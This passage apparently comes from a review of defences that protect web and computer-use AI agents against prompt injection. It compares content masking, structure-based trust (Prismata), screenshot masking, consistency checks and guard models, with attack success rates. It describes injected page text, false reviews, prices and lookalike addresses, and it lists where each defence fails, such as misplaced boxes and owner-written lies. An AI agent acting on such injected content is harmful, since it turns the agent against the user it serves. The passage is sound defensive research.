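A false answer can still fit, as in a scenario Nikolić and colleagues describe where one wrong "yes" leads the agent to invite a colleague to the wrong software project. The system also leaves the hotel's own "Cancel" button untouched, because the site's owner wrote it.

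On 100 tasks across ten purpose-built sites, three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. Strengthened attacks on a copy of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, succeeded 17% of the time without a defence and 0% with masking. When the researchers wrongly marked only the element that contained the injection, the rate was 6%. The test had only 12 attack goals, so this is hard to distinguish from the 8% rate with a simple warning in the agent's prompt.

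Most sites don't mark which content is untrusted, so the researchers also had a model infer this from the page's structure. To keep injections from reaching the model, the software first replaces all text with its length. The guarantee holds only if the model misses no untrusted content. Counted by groups of similar elements, it missed none on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab.

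### Trust from the page's structure

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also infers who wrote what, but limits the damage from a mistake. It relies on the path from the top of the DOM down to an element, which consists mostly of containers that the site's developers wrote. In a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites, only 1.2% of over 90,000 pieces of untrusted content lay on the path to a control.

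For each control, one model sees the user's task and that path, and decides whether the task requires the control. An injection elsewhere on the page can't influence this decision. A second process starts at the top and classifies each element as the work of the developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside source such as an advertiser. It sees an element's ancestors but not what is inside it, so a heading such as "Reviews" can reveal the boundary before any review text appears. An element never receives more trust than its parent. The permission for control e is the stricter of the two results:

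permission(e) = min(task check(e), origin check(e)).

The software removes content the task doesn't need and makes the rest of the untrusted content read-only. In the main tests, this lowered the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without an attack, the defended agent completed 26.6% of tasks, compared with 29.9% when undefended, a reduction of about one in nine completed tasks.

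Prismata uses two views but doesn't compare them. It works out permissions from the DOM, then transfers them to the accessibility tree, which the agent reads. Shared identifiers make the transfer easy, but text from one element can appear in another. For example, a developer can give a trusted "Reply" button a name taken from the title of a guest's review, so permissions based on DOM position need extra care with names.

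The system handles only text. Villa and colleagues write that the same permissions could extend to screenshots, but they leave this to future work. They also exclude attacks that use false reviews on tasks that require reading reviews, because these attacks need no extra permission.

### Finding the right pixels

An agent that works from screenshots needs the masks in the right places. Untrusted Content Masking changes the page's DOM so that the browser draws the placeholders, which avoids having to position them on the screenshot. Desktop programs have no DOM, so in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) edit the screenshot instead and use the accessibility tree to decide which parts the agent may see.

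Their system reverses the default. The content area starts fully masked, and the software uncovers only what it has reason to trust:

1. In advance, a model sees the tree's structure without its text and proposes rules for which elements the site or program controls. A further check removes rules that turn out to cover text from anyone else.
2. During the task, the software applies the rules to the current tree and finds the box of each trusted element.
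3. It uncovers those boxes in the screenshot and passes the image to the planning model.
4. It blocks any click or keystroke aimed at an area that is still masked.

This depends on the tree's bounding boxes matching the pixels in the screenshot, because the decision to trust an element is made in one view and applied to the other.

### When the tree is wrong

The accessibility tree may omit an element that is visible on screen, for instance because a developer marked it `aria-hidden`. The element's pixels then stay masked, so the agent may be unable to use a legitimate button, but no attacker gains anything. If everything were instead visible until a rule masked it, the same omission would expose the content.

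The accessibility tree may also put an element under the wrong parent. The attribute `aria-owns` lets a developer move an element to another branch, so a rule that trusts everything in a container could also trust material that appears outside that container on the page. Seip and colleagues list this as a difficulty of relying on the tree, and their check of each rule against the real text should catch some cases.

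A misplaced box can be a security problem, although Seip and colleagues argue that misalignment, like missing elements, reduces only usefulness. Their argument holds if the misalignment just leaves trusted content covered. But if the tree gives a trusted heading the coordinates of a guest's review, uncovering the heading's box would show the review. The consistency gate also depends on correct coordinates.

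The researchers tested the labelling on 160 hand-labelled screens. It covered all of the about 6,500 untrusted items that could contain free text. The test counts items in the tree, so it may not reveal errors in their positions. The labelling also masked much of the trusted content, 62% with the better of two rule-writing models and 77% with the other.

They also ran the automatic labelling from Untrusted Content Masking on the 115 web screens. It masked only about 5% of the trusted content but left 37% to 44% of the untrusted free text visible. These rates are far worse than those Nikolić and colleagues report, but the two tests counted different things, used different labelling models and defined untrusted content differently.

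One optional shortcut reveals short values such as prices and dates, regardless of who wrote them, because such values can't express an instruction. With the shortcut on, about 60% of the untrusted short values were visible, so a seller's false price could reach the agent as trusted content.

No attack succeeded against the full system on 185 tasks, while up to 46% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, depending on the set. But on harmless tasks taken from the Untrusted Content Masking study, the full system completed about 50%, compared with more than 90% for the undefended agent. The full system also used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

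Some tasks require the agent to act on a value from a masked area, such as a sender's e-mail address. A component without access to that value derives the expected value from trusted sources, such as the user's contact book, and a fixed program compares the two values. Because the attacker does not control the expected value, this consistency check can catch a lookalike address even when it is identical in every view of the page.

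### Using the defences together

Masking and consistency checks each handle manipulations that the other misses. Masking removes what third parties wrote from any view where it appears. The element rules can then test the site's own controls, which masking does not protect, before the agent makes a payment or takes another consequential action. Neither defence detects a lie that the site's owner repeats in every view.

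The consistency check has to run before masking, because a mask replaces text on the screen with a placeholder that no longer matches the DOM. The check can safely read the unmasked views if it is an ordinary program that only compares strings, since injected instructions have no effect on it.

A consistency check could also make masking safer. Before uncovering a box, the software could run OCR on its pixels and compare the result with the element's text in the tree. If they differed, the box would stay masked, so a wrong coordinate would reduce usefulness but not safety. No published test appears to combine the two methods in this way.

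Adding a guard model, or training the agent to resist false content, can help against visible instructions that the other methods miss. But stopping whenever either a consistency check or a guard raises an alarm increases false alarms. If the check flags 5% of honest pages, the guard flags 8% and their errors are independent, the agent is interrupted on 12.6% of honest pages. Stopping only when both raise an alarm lowers this to 0.4%, but then any attack that avoids one of the two gets through.

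The table lists the main defences. An asterisk marks a figure that can't be compared with any other row because its test, unit or kind of page was different. The two WARD rows share a test, as do the masking figures for Untrusted Content Masking and *Towards Safe Autonomy*.

| Defence | Views used | Catches | Misses | False alarms or harmless content blocked | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint (hidden-text filter) | DOM, rendered pixels | hidden text that resembles a prompt | visible text, hidden false facts | 0.09% of research papers* | 44 to 68 seconds per document* |
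| Consistency gate | element list, screenshot | swapped or outdated text in the list | false coordinates, the same lie in both views | up to 4 points more task error on simple pages* | 1.8 to 2.0 extra queries per action* |
| DOM Consistency | DOM, click position | fake notice in a picture advertisement | advertisement whose markup the attacker writes | 4 of 17 tasks* | about 2.1 times the model fees* |
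| WebAgentGuard | screenshot, displayed text | visible instructions | contradictions in labels or destinations | about 8% of pages in the pop-up test* | 3.2 seconds, in parallel* |
| SnapGuard | screenshot | plain dialogs, phrases that prompt actions | pop-ups adapted to its tests | 9% of images* | 1.8 seconds per image* |
| WARD | screenshot, HTML | openly malicious pop-ups | ordinary-looking pop-ups | 1.1% of harmless pop-ups | not reported |
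| WARD, retrained | screenshot, HTML | the benchmark's fixed pop-ups | newly adapted pop-ups not tested | 38.9% and 76.7% of harmless pop-ups | not reported |
| Untrusted Content Masking | DOM | third-party instructions in any view | the owner's own false content, false answers of the right type | about 5% of trusted content masked, with automatic labels | 1.05 to 1.84 times the undefended cost* |
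| Prismata | DOM, accessibility tree | third-party text that prompts actions outside the task | false reviews, instructions in pictures | task success down from 29.9% to 26.6%* | extra model calls for labelling |
| *Towards Safe Autonomy* | accessibility tree, screenshot | third-party instructions, substituted values | the owner's own false content, possibly misplaced boxes | 56% to 77% of trusted web content masked | 4.2 to 7.5 times the tokens* |
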